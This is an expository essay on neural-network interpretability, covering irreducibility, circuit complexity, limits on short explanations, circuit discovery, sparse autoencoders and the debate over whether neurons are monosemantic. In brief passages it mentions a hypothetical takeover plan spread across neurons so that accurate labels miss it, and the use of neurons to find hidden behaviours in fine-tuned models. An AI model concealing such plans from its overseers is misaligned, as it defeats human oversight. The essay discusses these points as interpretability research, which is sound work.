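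## Whether computational irreducibility applies to language models

Whether that applicant could ever get a full answer depends partly on whether Wolfram is right that trained networks are computationally irreducible. People use this idea to support three different claims about a network:

- Speed: there is no faster way to get the network's output than to run it.
- Length: no description shorter than the network reproduces it exactly.
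- Readability: there is no account of the network's steps that a person can follow.

Evidence for a claim about speed, length or readability isn't automatically evidence for the other two, because each claim can be true while the others are false. Wolfram still moves from speed to readability, and Cheng cites both Wolfram and a theorem about length as work related to an argument about readable rules.

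### Examples that separate the claims

Rule 30 may be a case where only the speed claim holds. As far as anyone knows, finding the value of a distant cell takes a great deal of computation. But the rule fits on one line, and a child could work out any step with pencil and paper.

For the length claim, imagine an alphabetical directory that gives each of a million customers a random ten-digit number. Because the digits are random, the directory can't be made much shorter without losing information. A clerk looks up a name by reading from the first entry, but could find any name in about 20 comparisons by opening the directory in the middle and repeatedly halving what remains. Both methods are easy to follow.

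Wolfram's array for the 50-step task seems to satisfy only the readability claim. He could see no mechanism in most arrays of this kind. But anyone who knows the task can say when the pattern ends without running the array. If the random mutations came from an ordinary pseudo-random generator, the search program and the generator's starting number reproduce the array exactly, and for a large array they are much shorter than a list of the rule at every position.

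A proof that no method can produce a language model's output faster than running the model would not show that the model is impossible to explain. Even a short program that reproduced the model exactly might leave its predictions unexplained.

### How much a single forward pass can do

A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers (34 in the Gemma model), however long the prompt is. To study what a transformer cannot compute in a fixed number of layers, theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that work on zeros and ones. (These are not the circuits of mechanistic interpretability.) A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) compares depth to running time on an ideal computer that can do any number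 of operations at once.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that shallow circuits can simulate a class of transformers whose activations have a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens. The circuits' depth doesn't grow with n, and their size grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The circuits use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extended the result to precision far higher than is used in practice, so limited precision isn't the main reason it holds.

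The simulation is proved, but the limits that people draw from it mostly depend on unproved assumptions. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) notes that if a task is outside TC⁰, these transformers can't do it in general, but nobody has shown that most of the tasks that seem to need many sequential steps are outside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that a single pass can't solve every problem that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time, provided that some of those problems need more than a logarithmic amount of memory, as theorists generally believe. They suspect that the same limit applies to any architecture parallel enough to train at large scale.

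Rule 30 shows what the limit could mean in practice. Suppose a transformer has to give the colour of a cell many rows down in one pass, without a shortcut. A layer can cover several rows at once, because a cell's colour after r rows depends on only 2r + 1 cells in the starting row. The layer can store every outcome if it has one neuron for each possible pattern of those cells. Covering 10 rows takes 2²¹ neurons, or about 2 million, so 34 such layers could reach row 340. Covering 20 rows per layer takes about 2.2 trillion neurons. For rows beyond the reach of its layers, the model needs a shortcut or it will get cells wrong. The Wolfram Institute's 59-layer network made more errors as the pattern continued, which roughly fits this account, though imperfect training could have the same effect.

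A forward pass therefore cannot contain the kind of process that Wolfram often illustrates, in which thousands of rows each depend on the one before. It could still be irreducible in its total amount of work, if no program can compute the same probabilities in far fewer than the roughly 2N operations that a model with N parameters uses. Nobody has proved this for any language model, and it is very hard to prove that a particular function needs many operations. Models can often do without whole layers, which suggests that fewer operations are enough to approximate the output, but not that they are enough to compute it exactly.

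A shallow computation isn't necessarily readable either. A lookup table that lists every input needs only a few layers of gates, and its entries may follow no pattern. If the circuit for each input length can be chosen freely, TC⁰ includes some problems that no computer program can solve.

### What changes when the model writes out its reasoning

When a model writes text, layer 21 can use what layer 20 computed at earlier tokens, but layer 5 can't. A chain of computation with more steps than the model has layers therefore has to go through a token the model has written. If the vocabulary has 262,144 tokens (2¹⁸), each token carries at most 18 bits.

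Writing out intermediate steps greatly extends what a model can compute. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a constant-depth transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. For rule 30, a model could write out the rows one after another. Reaching row 1,000 would take about a million written cells, roughly one for each update that the rule itself requires.

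Irreducibility is thus more likely in long generated reasoning than in a single pass. If a task has no shortcut, nobody can reliably predict the model's final answer without doing a comparable amount of work. But the reasoning may still be readable, because the text divides the computation into stretches no longer than one pass. In principle, a reader could follow a million correct updates of rule 30, and "it applied the rule a million times" would be a good summary. This assumes that the text reflects how the model got its answer, which isn't guaranteed.

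The model produces "Austin" from the Dallas prompt in a single pass through a few dozen layers, so a long irreducible process can't be the reason that the parts of that computation beyond the route through Texas are hard to explain. A more likely reason is the number of operations the model performs in parallel.

### Why most functions have no short description

The length claim has a rigorous proof for nearly all functions. Take a function that answers yes or no to each of 16 possible inputs. Its table of answers has 16 bits, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such functions. To save ten bits, a description must have at most six bits, and there are only

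1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127

strings of zeros and ones that short. At most 127 of the 65,536 functions, or 0.19%, can have such a description, no matter how cleverly someone designs the language.

In general, there are 2^(k+1) − 1 strings with at most k bits. Among the 2ⁿ functions whose tables have n bits, the share that a description can give exactly with ten bits saved is less than

2^(n−9) / 2ⁿ = 1/512,

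which is under 0.2%.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI systems. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A change of programming language changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on f. Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem concerns a model f and an explanation g that is simpler by more than some constant c:

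If K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x.

If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) would then be at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of K. It is true of every function, including very simple ones, so it can't show that language models are especially hard to explain. Rao assumes that an explanation is a function from inputs to outputs, whereas a narrative explanation describes steps. The theorem also requires only one disagreement, so an explanation that was wrong about one prompt in a trillion would satisfy it.

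K(f) can also be far smaller than the file that stores a network. The addition network's parameters take up over 7 million bits at 32 bits each. If f is only the answer the network picks, "Add the numbers and take the remainder modulo 113" describes it except for any mistakes. Each mistake adds about 21 bits, 14 to identify the pair of numbers and 7 to give the wrong answer. If f also includes the exact probabilities, its shortest description may be very long because it has to reproduce the noise that Nanda and colleagues found the network could do without, which would make it a worse explanation.

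The counting argument applies to functions picked at random, which would predict text no better than chance, whereas training selects functions that predict it well. A trained language model may still be hard to compress, because it also stores many arbitrary facts and may keep traces of its random starting weights. A full record of its training usually wouldn't be a shorter description, because the data take up far more space than the weights. Nobody knows K, the length of the shortest exact description, for a large model, and no general method can calculate it.

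Rao also shows that the number of bits needed to describe a smooth function with d inputs may grow exponentially with d. This is an upper limit, and some smooth functions need far fewer bits. For example, the average of a thousand numbers is a smooth function with a thousand inputs, but it can be described in one line. It is a counterexample to the lower limit that Rao claims for every function of this kind.

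### A theorem that includes performance

Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove a more informative result in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. Four things can't all be true at once: the correct outputs are complex, the model predicts them well, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any desired precision.

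Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to output y for prompt x, and C(y|x) the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. If ℓ is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on that prompt, then

−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model or the prompt. The idea is that someone who has the explanation can work out the probabilities, and then needs only about −log₂ Q(y|x) further bits to specify y. Together, the explanation and those bits amount to a program for y, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program.

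Suppose the shortest program for some output takes 10,000 bits, and the model gives this output a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Ignoring the constant, the explanation for this one prompt then needs nearly 9,000 bits, which is more than a thousand ordinary characters. An explanation of the whole model has to be at least about as long as the longest explanation for any single prompt.

For a single next token, however, the bound is very weak. With 2¹⁸ tokens in the vocabulary, 18 bits plus a constant are enough to name any of them, so C(y|x) can't be larger than that. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short explanation of why a model predicted "Austin". It matters mostly for long, complex outputs that the model nonetheless predicts with confidence.

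Suzuki and Wang say they have not measured how complex the correct outputs are for language and see little hope of calculating it. They take the long failure of shorter programs to write good text as a sign that this complexity is high. Their theorem doesn't cover explanations that are only partly faithful, or limits on computing time. They conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application. Nanda's team recommends something similar for other reasons.

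### Predicting less than everything

An irreducible process can also become predictable if less detail is needed. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed this for cellular automata in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004). They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, kept only some of the information about each block, and looked for a simpler rule that the blocks follow. They found one for several automata, including at least one that can carry out any computation.

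Rule 146, which Wolfram used in his arrays, shows how this works. It makes a cell black when all three cells above it are black, or when the only black one is at the left or right end. The resulting patterns often look random. But three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in the row above. If we divide the row into blocks of three cells and record only whether each block is completely black, a block will be completely black three rows later exactly when it and both of its neighbours are completely black now.

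One can predict this record after 3t rows without running the rule, by checking whether 2t + 1 neighbouring blocks in the starting row are all black. But the prediction may not be about anything interesting. Long runs of black cells are rare in a random starting row, so nearly every entry in the record soon becomes "no black blocks", even if the detailed pattern keeps changing.

A language model's exact probabilities could likewise be irreducible even if it is easy to predict that the next word will be a state capital. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that an explanation can be complete at one level and ignore details at others. For example, researchers have explained fact retrieval in models by describing what whole sub-modules do, without mentioning neurons. Neuroscientists studying how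 the brain segments speech made progress by looking at the rhythms of groups of neurons rather than the connections between individual ones.

This is a good reason not to assume that an irreducible computation is unreadable, but it doesn't show that language models have a useful coarser level of description. Israeli and Goldenfeld could test many ways of grouping cells because the rules they studied have only eight entries. Vilas and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers usually choose their level of description arbitrarily, for example by copying earlier studies.

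### Finding a circuit can be hard even if it exists

Even if a network contains a small, readable mechanism, somebody still has to find it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much computation this takes in multi-layer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of neurons. Transformers contain such layers, so the results also matter for attempts to find circuits of neurons in language models.

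One problem Adolfi and colleagues study is finding at most u neurons in a network that, with all the others removed, still produce the full network's output on a given input. A proposed set is easy to check by running it, but a network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sets. The researchers prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no method can solve it for every network in time that grows as a fixed power of the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

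The problem is harder still if the set has to work on all possible inputs, because checking even one set may then mean going through a huge number of inputs. A circuit that passes a test on one dataset can easily fail elsewhere, as happened with Chinchilla when the format of the task changed. The problem remains hard even if the search is limited to shallow networks, or if a set somewhat larger than the smallest one is acceptable. Adolfi and colleagues get similar results for finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output.

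One of their results applies to the applicant whom the bank's model turned down, who might want to know the smallest set of facts that was enough to settle the decision, whatever else was in the application. Finding such a set is NP-hard in general, even for a network with a single hidden layer.

Some less ambitious searches are easy. For example, one can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The set that remained just before the change still gives the original output, and the last neuron removed is necessary for it to do so. The set may also contain many neurons that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think a well-known automated method for finding circuits mostly does something like this, which would help explain why its results vary so much between tasks and settings.

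*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes another fast method, CircuitLasso. The computation it requires grows roughly with the square of the number of locations that researchers include. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest working circuit in every network.

The proofs concern the worst case. They translate known hard problems into networks that training may never produce. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have some structure that makes the search easy, though they think the evidence so far is against it. Some of the problems also have the same form as logic puzzles that existing programs often handle well in practice, despite the bad worst case.

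An explanation also may not need the smallest circuit. Nanda and colleagues found the addition algorithm by recognising sines and cosines in the weights, rather than by searching through sets of neurons. If trained networks are as hard to search as the worst cases, explanations may still exist, but researchers will depend on insights of this kind to find them, and such insights are difficult to automate.

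### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

One way to test whether a claimed mechanism gives a shortcut is to use it in a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) reports on 151 transformers trained to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no neuron layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible sequences proves its accuracy, and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

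The models turned out to use a simple method in which the head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so a 60 gets just over half of the attention even when the other three numbers are 59. Unlike a matrix of random numbers, the matrix behind these attention scores consisted almost entirely of one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next strongest.

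Gross and colleagues used this understanding to write proofs that need far fewer operations. One uses the fact that the model is right about a sequence if it is right about every one of a particular set of simplified versions, each with at most three different numbers. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, about 4 million times fewer than trying every sequence would take, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95%. A proof that uses more of the mechanism needs only a sixteenth as many operations, but it guarantees just 70%. Without a trick for combining the errors of different parts, the guarantee drops to 35%, and some other short proofs guarantee almost nothing.

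The short proofs give such loose bounds on accuracy because the network contains more than the described mechanism. Each part also has small irregularities, and a short proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. They don't in the real models, but Gross and colleagues have no short explanation of why, and they speculate that for many networks none exists.

This result partly supports both sides. Using the mechanism reduces the computation by a factor of millions, at least for a claim about average accuracy. But even in a tiny, well-understood network, what the mechanism leaves out seems to just happen to be harmless. Proof may also be too strict a standard. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of how errors typically combine.

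### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded this work, studies estimates of that kind. It has also proposed a conjecture that conflicts with Wolfram's view of training as finding a computation that "just happens to achieve the right results". The conjecture is based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that outrageous coincidences in mathematics have a reason.

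ARC's Eric Neyman stated a precise version in *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025). It concerns reversible Boolean circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits and never give the same output for two different inputs. Suppose that for some circuit, no input that ends in n zeros has an output that also ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with this ending, and a random output has it with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so one would expect about

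2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ

such cases. For n = 10 this is 1,024. If the outputs behaved like independent random strings, the probability of finding none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than one in 10⁴⁴⁰.

The conjecture is that such circuits always have a checkable reason for their unusual property, meaning that there is a fast program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice and checks them. For every circuit with the property, some advice of reasonable length makes the program accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice does. The advice only has to point out some structure that random circuits lack. It doesn't have to be a proof, since the program may wrongly accept a few circuits.

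The conjecture is unproved, and applying it to neural networks requires a further assumption. ARC hopes that if a trained network does something that would be extremely unlikely for random weights, its weights contain a reason for this behavior that a program could check. One would not expect a network with random weights to predict text as a language model does.

Wolfram could reply that no further reason is needed, because training selected the network for its results. Selection explains why people end up with a network that works, but it doesn't identify what in the weights makes it work, which is what ARC's conjecture is about. The conjecture doesn't require a reason for small coincidences, since a search that tries 50,000 mutations can easily find something with odds of one in a thousand.

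A network could perform well because of a very large number of such small accidents, each of which training kept because it helped a little. The reason for its performance might then be a list of all of them. The conjecture allows this, because "reasonable length" only means that the advice grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. For a model with billions of parameters, the advice could run to billions of bits, so ARC could be right that there is always a reason even if it is too long for anyone to read.

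## Whether a network's parts have describable meanings

A person may be able to understand individual parts of a language model even if a full list of them would be too long to read. The obvious candidates for these parts are the model's neurons, or the features that researchers extract from its activations. Researchers disagree about how many of these a short phrase can describe.

### Labelling neurons

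The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 helped convince many researchers that most single neurons have no such description. In 2023, OpenAI tested this on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 read short texts marked with a neuron's activation at each token and wrote a phrase describing what the neuron seemed to respond to. OpenAI then used only that phrase to estimate the neuron's activation on other texts. The phrase's score was roughly the correlation between the estimates and the real activations.

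About 1.7% of the neurons had a label that scored above 0.7, a level at which the estimates account for around half of the variation. This count used a mix of random texts and texts that strongly activated the neuron. On random texts alone, only about 0.2% of the neurons passed. The labels tended to fit only the texts that activated a neuron most strongly. A label like "references to Canada" may describe the ten texts that activate a neuron most, but not the thousands that activate it weakly.

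In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe polysemantic neurons as widespread and say that methods that label a neuron in a single pass don't capture its several meanings faithfully.

### Dictionaries of features

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried to find more readable units in Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of the network, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. When the researchers fixed that feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

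However, the features depended on the size of the dictionary. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven for narrower topics. Researchers call this feature splitting.

The training penalty on total feature strength encourages a dictionary to learn features that combine topics. Suppose an activation consists of a "San Francisco" direction and a perpendicular "earthquake" direction, each at strength 1. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs a total strength of 2 to reconstruct the activation. A feature for earthquakes in San Francisco, pointing halfway between the two, can reconstruct it alone at strength √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the combined feature whenever the dictionary has room for it, even if the network handles the two topics separately. The general San Francisco feature may then stay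 inactive on texts about earthquakes there, so its label will be wrong about those texts.

Researchers choose a dictionary's size, so that size doesn't show how many concepts a model has. Choosing a small dictionary to avoid splitting features leaves more of the activations unexplained. Anthropic's three dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% could be unexplained. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could name them all.

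The part of a network's activity that the features leave out also affects performance. In 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions built from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, the Anthropic researcher who led *Zoom In*, as worrying that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

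### The strong feature hypothesis

Better dictionaries would help only if networks consist of features. Lewis Smith, who led Google DeepMind's comparison of probes and autoencoders, questioned whether they do in a 2024 essay. He accepts that networks represent some properties as directions, but he thinks the strong feature hypothesis could well be false. According to this hypothesis, practically everything in a network's activations is a combination of such features, each with its own meaning. If that were true, a complete list of labelled features would come close to an explanation of the network.

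One reason for doubt is that a system can behave according to a rule that no part of it represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was true and helped people play against the program, but nothing in the code stated such a goal. The tendency came from many other rules working together, so labelling each rule separately would not have revealed it.

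In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin suggests another gap: networks may encode both the identity of features and how they combine, while ordinary autoencoders are designed to find only the identities.

A part may also have a simple meaning that the researcher studying it doesn't know. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who had never studied thermodynamics might see no pattern in the texts that activate it.

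The network that adds modulo 113 is a real example. At one of its frequencies, k = 52, the answers 4, 17, 30, 67 and 80 all lie within 13 degrees of each other on the circle. A neuron that responds to this part of the circle would seem to respond to an arbitrary mixture of numbers, but someone who knows about the circle can describe it in a few words.

### Cammarata's change of mind

Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that researchers have made this mistake about neurons in general. He helped write *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI labelling project, so he is arguing partly against his own earlier work. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay he published on 15 October 2026, presents the "working hypothesis" that neurons mostly group related things together and that researchers can study them directly instead of first training an autoencoder.

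His best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he says he looked again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asked for the first time what single thing the neuron might detect. His answer was a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the nose of a bullet train and reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron.

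Pool tables and bullet trains are good evidence for the new description, since nobody would expect a neuron for cats and cars to respond to them. The description fits cats' legs less obviously, which *Zoom In* had also listed. Head Topics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. If the neuron responds more to a V on a cat than to a V drawn on paper, "V shape" is only part of its description. Researchers could check by showing the network plain V shapes and pictures of cats with unusually round faces.

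Cammarata also reinterprets the original example of superposition in a circuit, a car feature that seemed to spread over dog neurons. He says that no later neuron uses that combination to detect cars. He reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose, such as the direction an object faces, in cars, dogs and other things. On this reading, the "dog neurons" received input from the car feature because cars and dogs can share a pose. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure superposition would require.

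InceptionV1's last layer still contained many neurons that nobody could interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture and poor tools. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He judged 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer to be easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had neurons for broader categories, for example one for all cars where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds.

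This last result is probably Cammarata's strongest evidence against superposition in image networks. If networks use the same neurons for unrelated things when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should do this the most. But the toy networks that showed superposition had to reconstruct every feature of their input, whereas an image classifier can ignore distinctions that don't help it classify. The result may therefore hold for classifiers but not for language models, which have to use a vast number of rare facts.

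Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain the mixtures that remain. A neuron starts with one meaning and adds others during training, each growing out of an earlier one. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He traces the idea to a 2021 paper he worked on about CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes a CLIP neuron that responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. That mixture doesn't seem arbitrary to someone who understands the connection.

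Another neuron, in a frontier language model, responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

Such cases show that researchers can give up too early, but not that every mixture has an explanation of this kind, because a person who looks long enough can find something in common between almost any two things. Hyperdimensional describes an imaginary neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, and points out that Italy produces them all. A description found in this way is convincing only if it also predicts examples beyond those used to find it.

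Researchers can also use training checkpoints to test whether a neuron developed in the order recursive generalization predicts. In this case, the neuron should respond first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Even if it does, predicting the finished neuron's behavior requires knowing all its branches. A reader given only the label "iy" could not guess that the neuron also responds to "do it yourself".

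### What the percentages count

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have a single main job, although many of these also respond to a few related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in most recent language models compute

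a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x),

where x is the vector the neuron reads, g and u are learned weights, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). SiLU is near zero when z is very negative and near z when z is large, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, a has the same sign as u·x. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. A positive activation pushes the stream towards w, and a negative one pushes it the opposite way.

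Counting poles instead of neurons can overstate how many neurons have a single meaning. A neuron that responded to Paris on its positive side and to chess openings on its negative side would count as two poles with one meaning each, though most people would say the neuron has two unrelated meanings. If 90% of poles had a single meaning, independently of the opposite pole, both poles would have one in only 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons could still have a different meaning on each side.

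The 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 come from different models, units and criteria, though many news reports set them side by side. Cammarata's team also re-examined GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that, based on a random sample of 500 neurons, he now thinks that about 70% of the model's neurons have one main meaning.

| Audit | Unit | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | neuron | a label that predicts activations with a score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
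| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | neuron | one main meaning | about 70% of 500 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | pole | one main job | roughly 90% |

The two GPT-2 XL audits are the most useful comparison because they examine the same network. Its neurons didn't change, so the increase from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a more lenient criterion, or both. The sampling error on the 70% is only about four percentage points either way, too small to explain the increase. Scoring the new labels by the 2023 method would show how much of the increase comes from the tools.

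None of these percentages shows whether language models use superposition, because a neuron can be polysemantic without it. Suppose two neurons hold p + q and p − q, where p and q are features. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are as many neurons as features, and half the neurons' sum is p and half their difference is q. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to a residual stream that is only 1,600 numbers wide. If each neuron had a single, distinct meaning, the stream would be in superposition because it would have to carry far more meanings than it has numbers.

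### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher…*, he thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata partly concedes this in a footnote. He says the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which he would count as related. He also says that some apparent extra jobs come from faulty tools. The Titanic neuron often detects that the word "boat" is about to come, and a tool that looked only at earlier text missed this. He included an overall figure because early readers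 wanted a rough number, but he thinks the reasons things share a neuron matter more.

This is a fair answer to the question of whether networks mix things arbitrarily, but it doesn't help much to predict when a neuron will activate. A person who knows only that a neuron is "about the Titanic" can't say whether a paragraph on steam engines will activate it, or how strongly.

Nanda also worries that accurate labels may be incomplete. In an example Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The labels for both neurons could be accurate without revealing the plan.

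Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post…* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage. He put the share of the best models' internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%.

Hilton's figure could be so low even if most neurons have clear labels, partly because of the connections between neurons. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, so a neuron in one layer could directly affect a neuron in a later one in about 46 billion pairs. A label describes what a neuron responds to, but the network's behaviour also depends on which of these effects matter for a given text, and on the attention heads.

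Cammarata replies that this should get easier as researchers label more of the network. He compares it to a crossword, where each solved word limits what the others can be. His most hopeful conclusion is that studying neurons directly might be most of what the field needs, but he calls this "highly speculative". After the essay spread, he told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far and that he doesn't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

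Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. At the time, others could check little. The essay called its language-model audits preliminary and promised a technical paper.

### The technical paper and the first outside tests

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (10 November 2026). In each layer of such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons, called experts.

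They first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. The weak activations therefore seem to matter little, which is a good reply to the complaint that labels fit only the strongest examples. But the loss is an average, so the same rise could come from a slight worsening on every token or from rare large errors, which may be the important ones for safety. For example, the average would rise by the same amount if the loss on just one token in a hundred went from average to nearly four times the average.

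They then grouped each neuron's activations by the neurons that cause them and those that use them. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron had a main role related to Colorado and a rare one related to tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom has anything to do with what a neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to passages about Colorado, for example, even the vague description "American states" might be enough. It would be harder to distinguish those passages from ones about Utah.

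A more demanding test switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. So the descriptions do predict new cases, though mostly for strong activations, and this answers a good part of Potts's criticism.

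The results may also depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks how accurate the descriptions would be on jailbreaks, gibberish, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. The worry is reasonable because the BERT study mentioned earlier found a neuron whose apparent meaning vanished on a different set of texts. Unusual prompts are also where people most need to predict what a model will do.

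Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs look unrelated, and an existing automated description of them doesn't mention John, but its effect is the same in both cases.

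In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's general view but doesn't test his 90% figure, which concerns what neurons respond to. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so the stored fact was readable but spread out.

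In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

The Goodfire paper took its sparsity figures from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous study not formally reviewed, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

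Tigges and colleagues report that their procedure keeps 7.8% of the active neurons in Goodfire's model. This figure excludes the one expert that processes every token, which they left untouched. With that expert's neurons included, the procedure keeps about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together would lower this to 12%.

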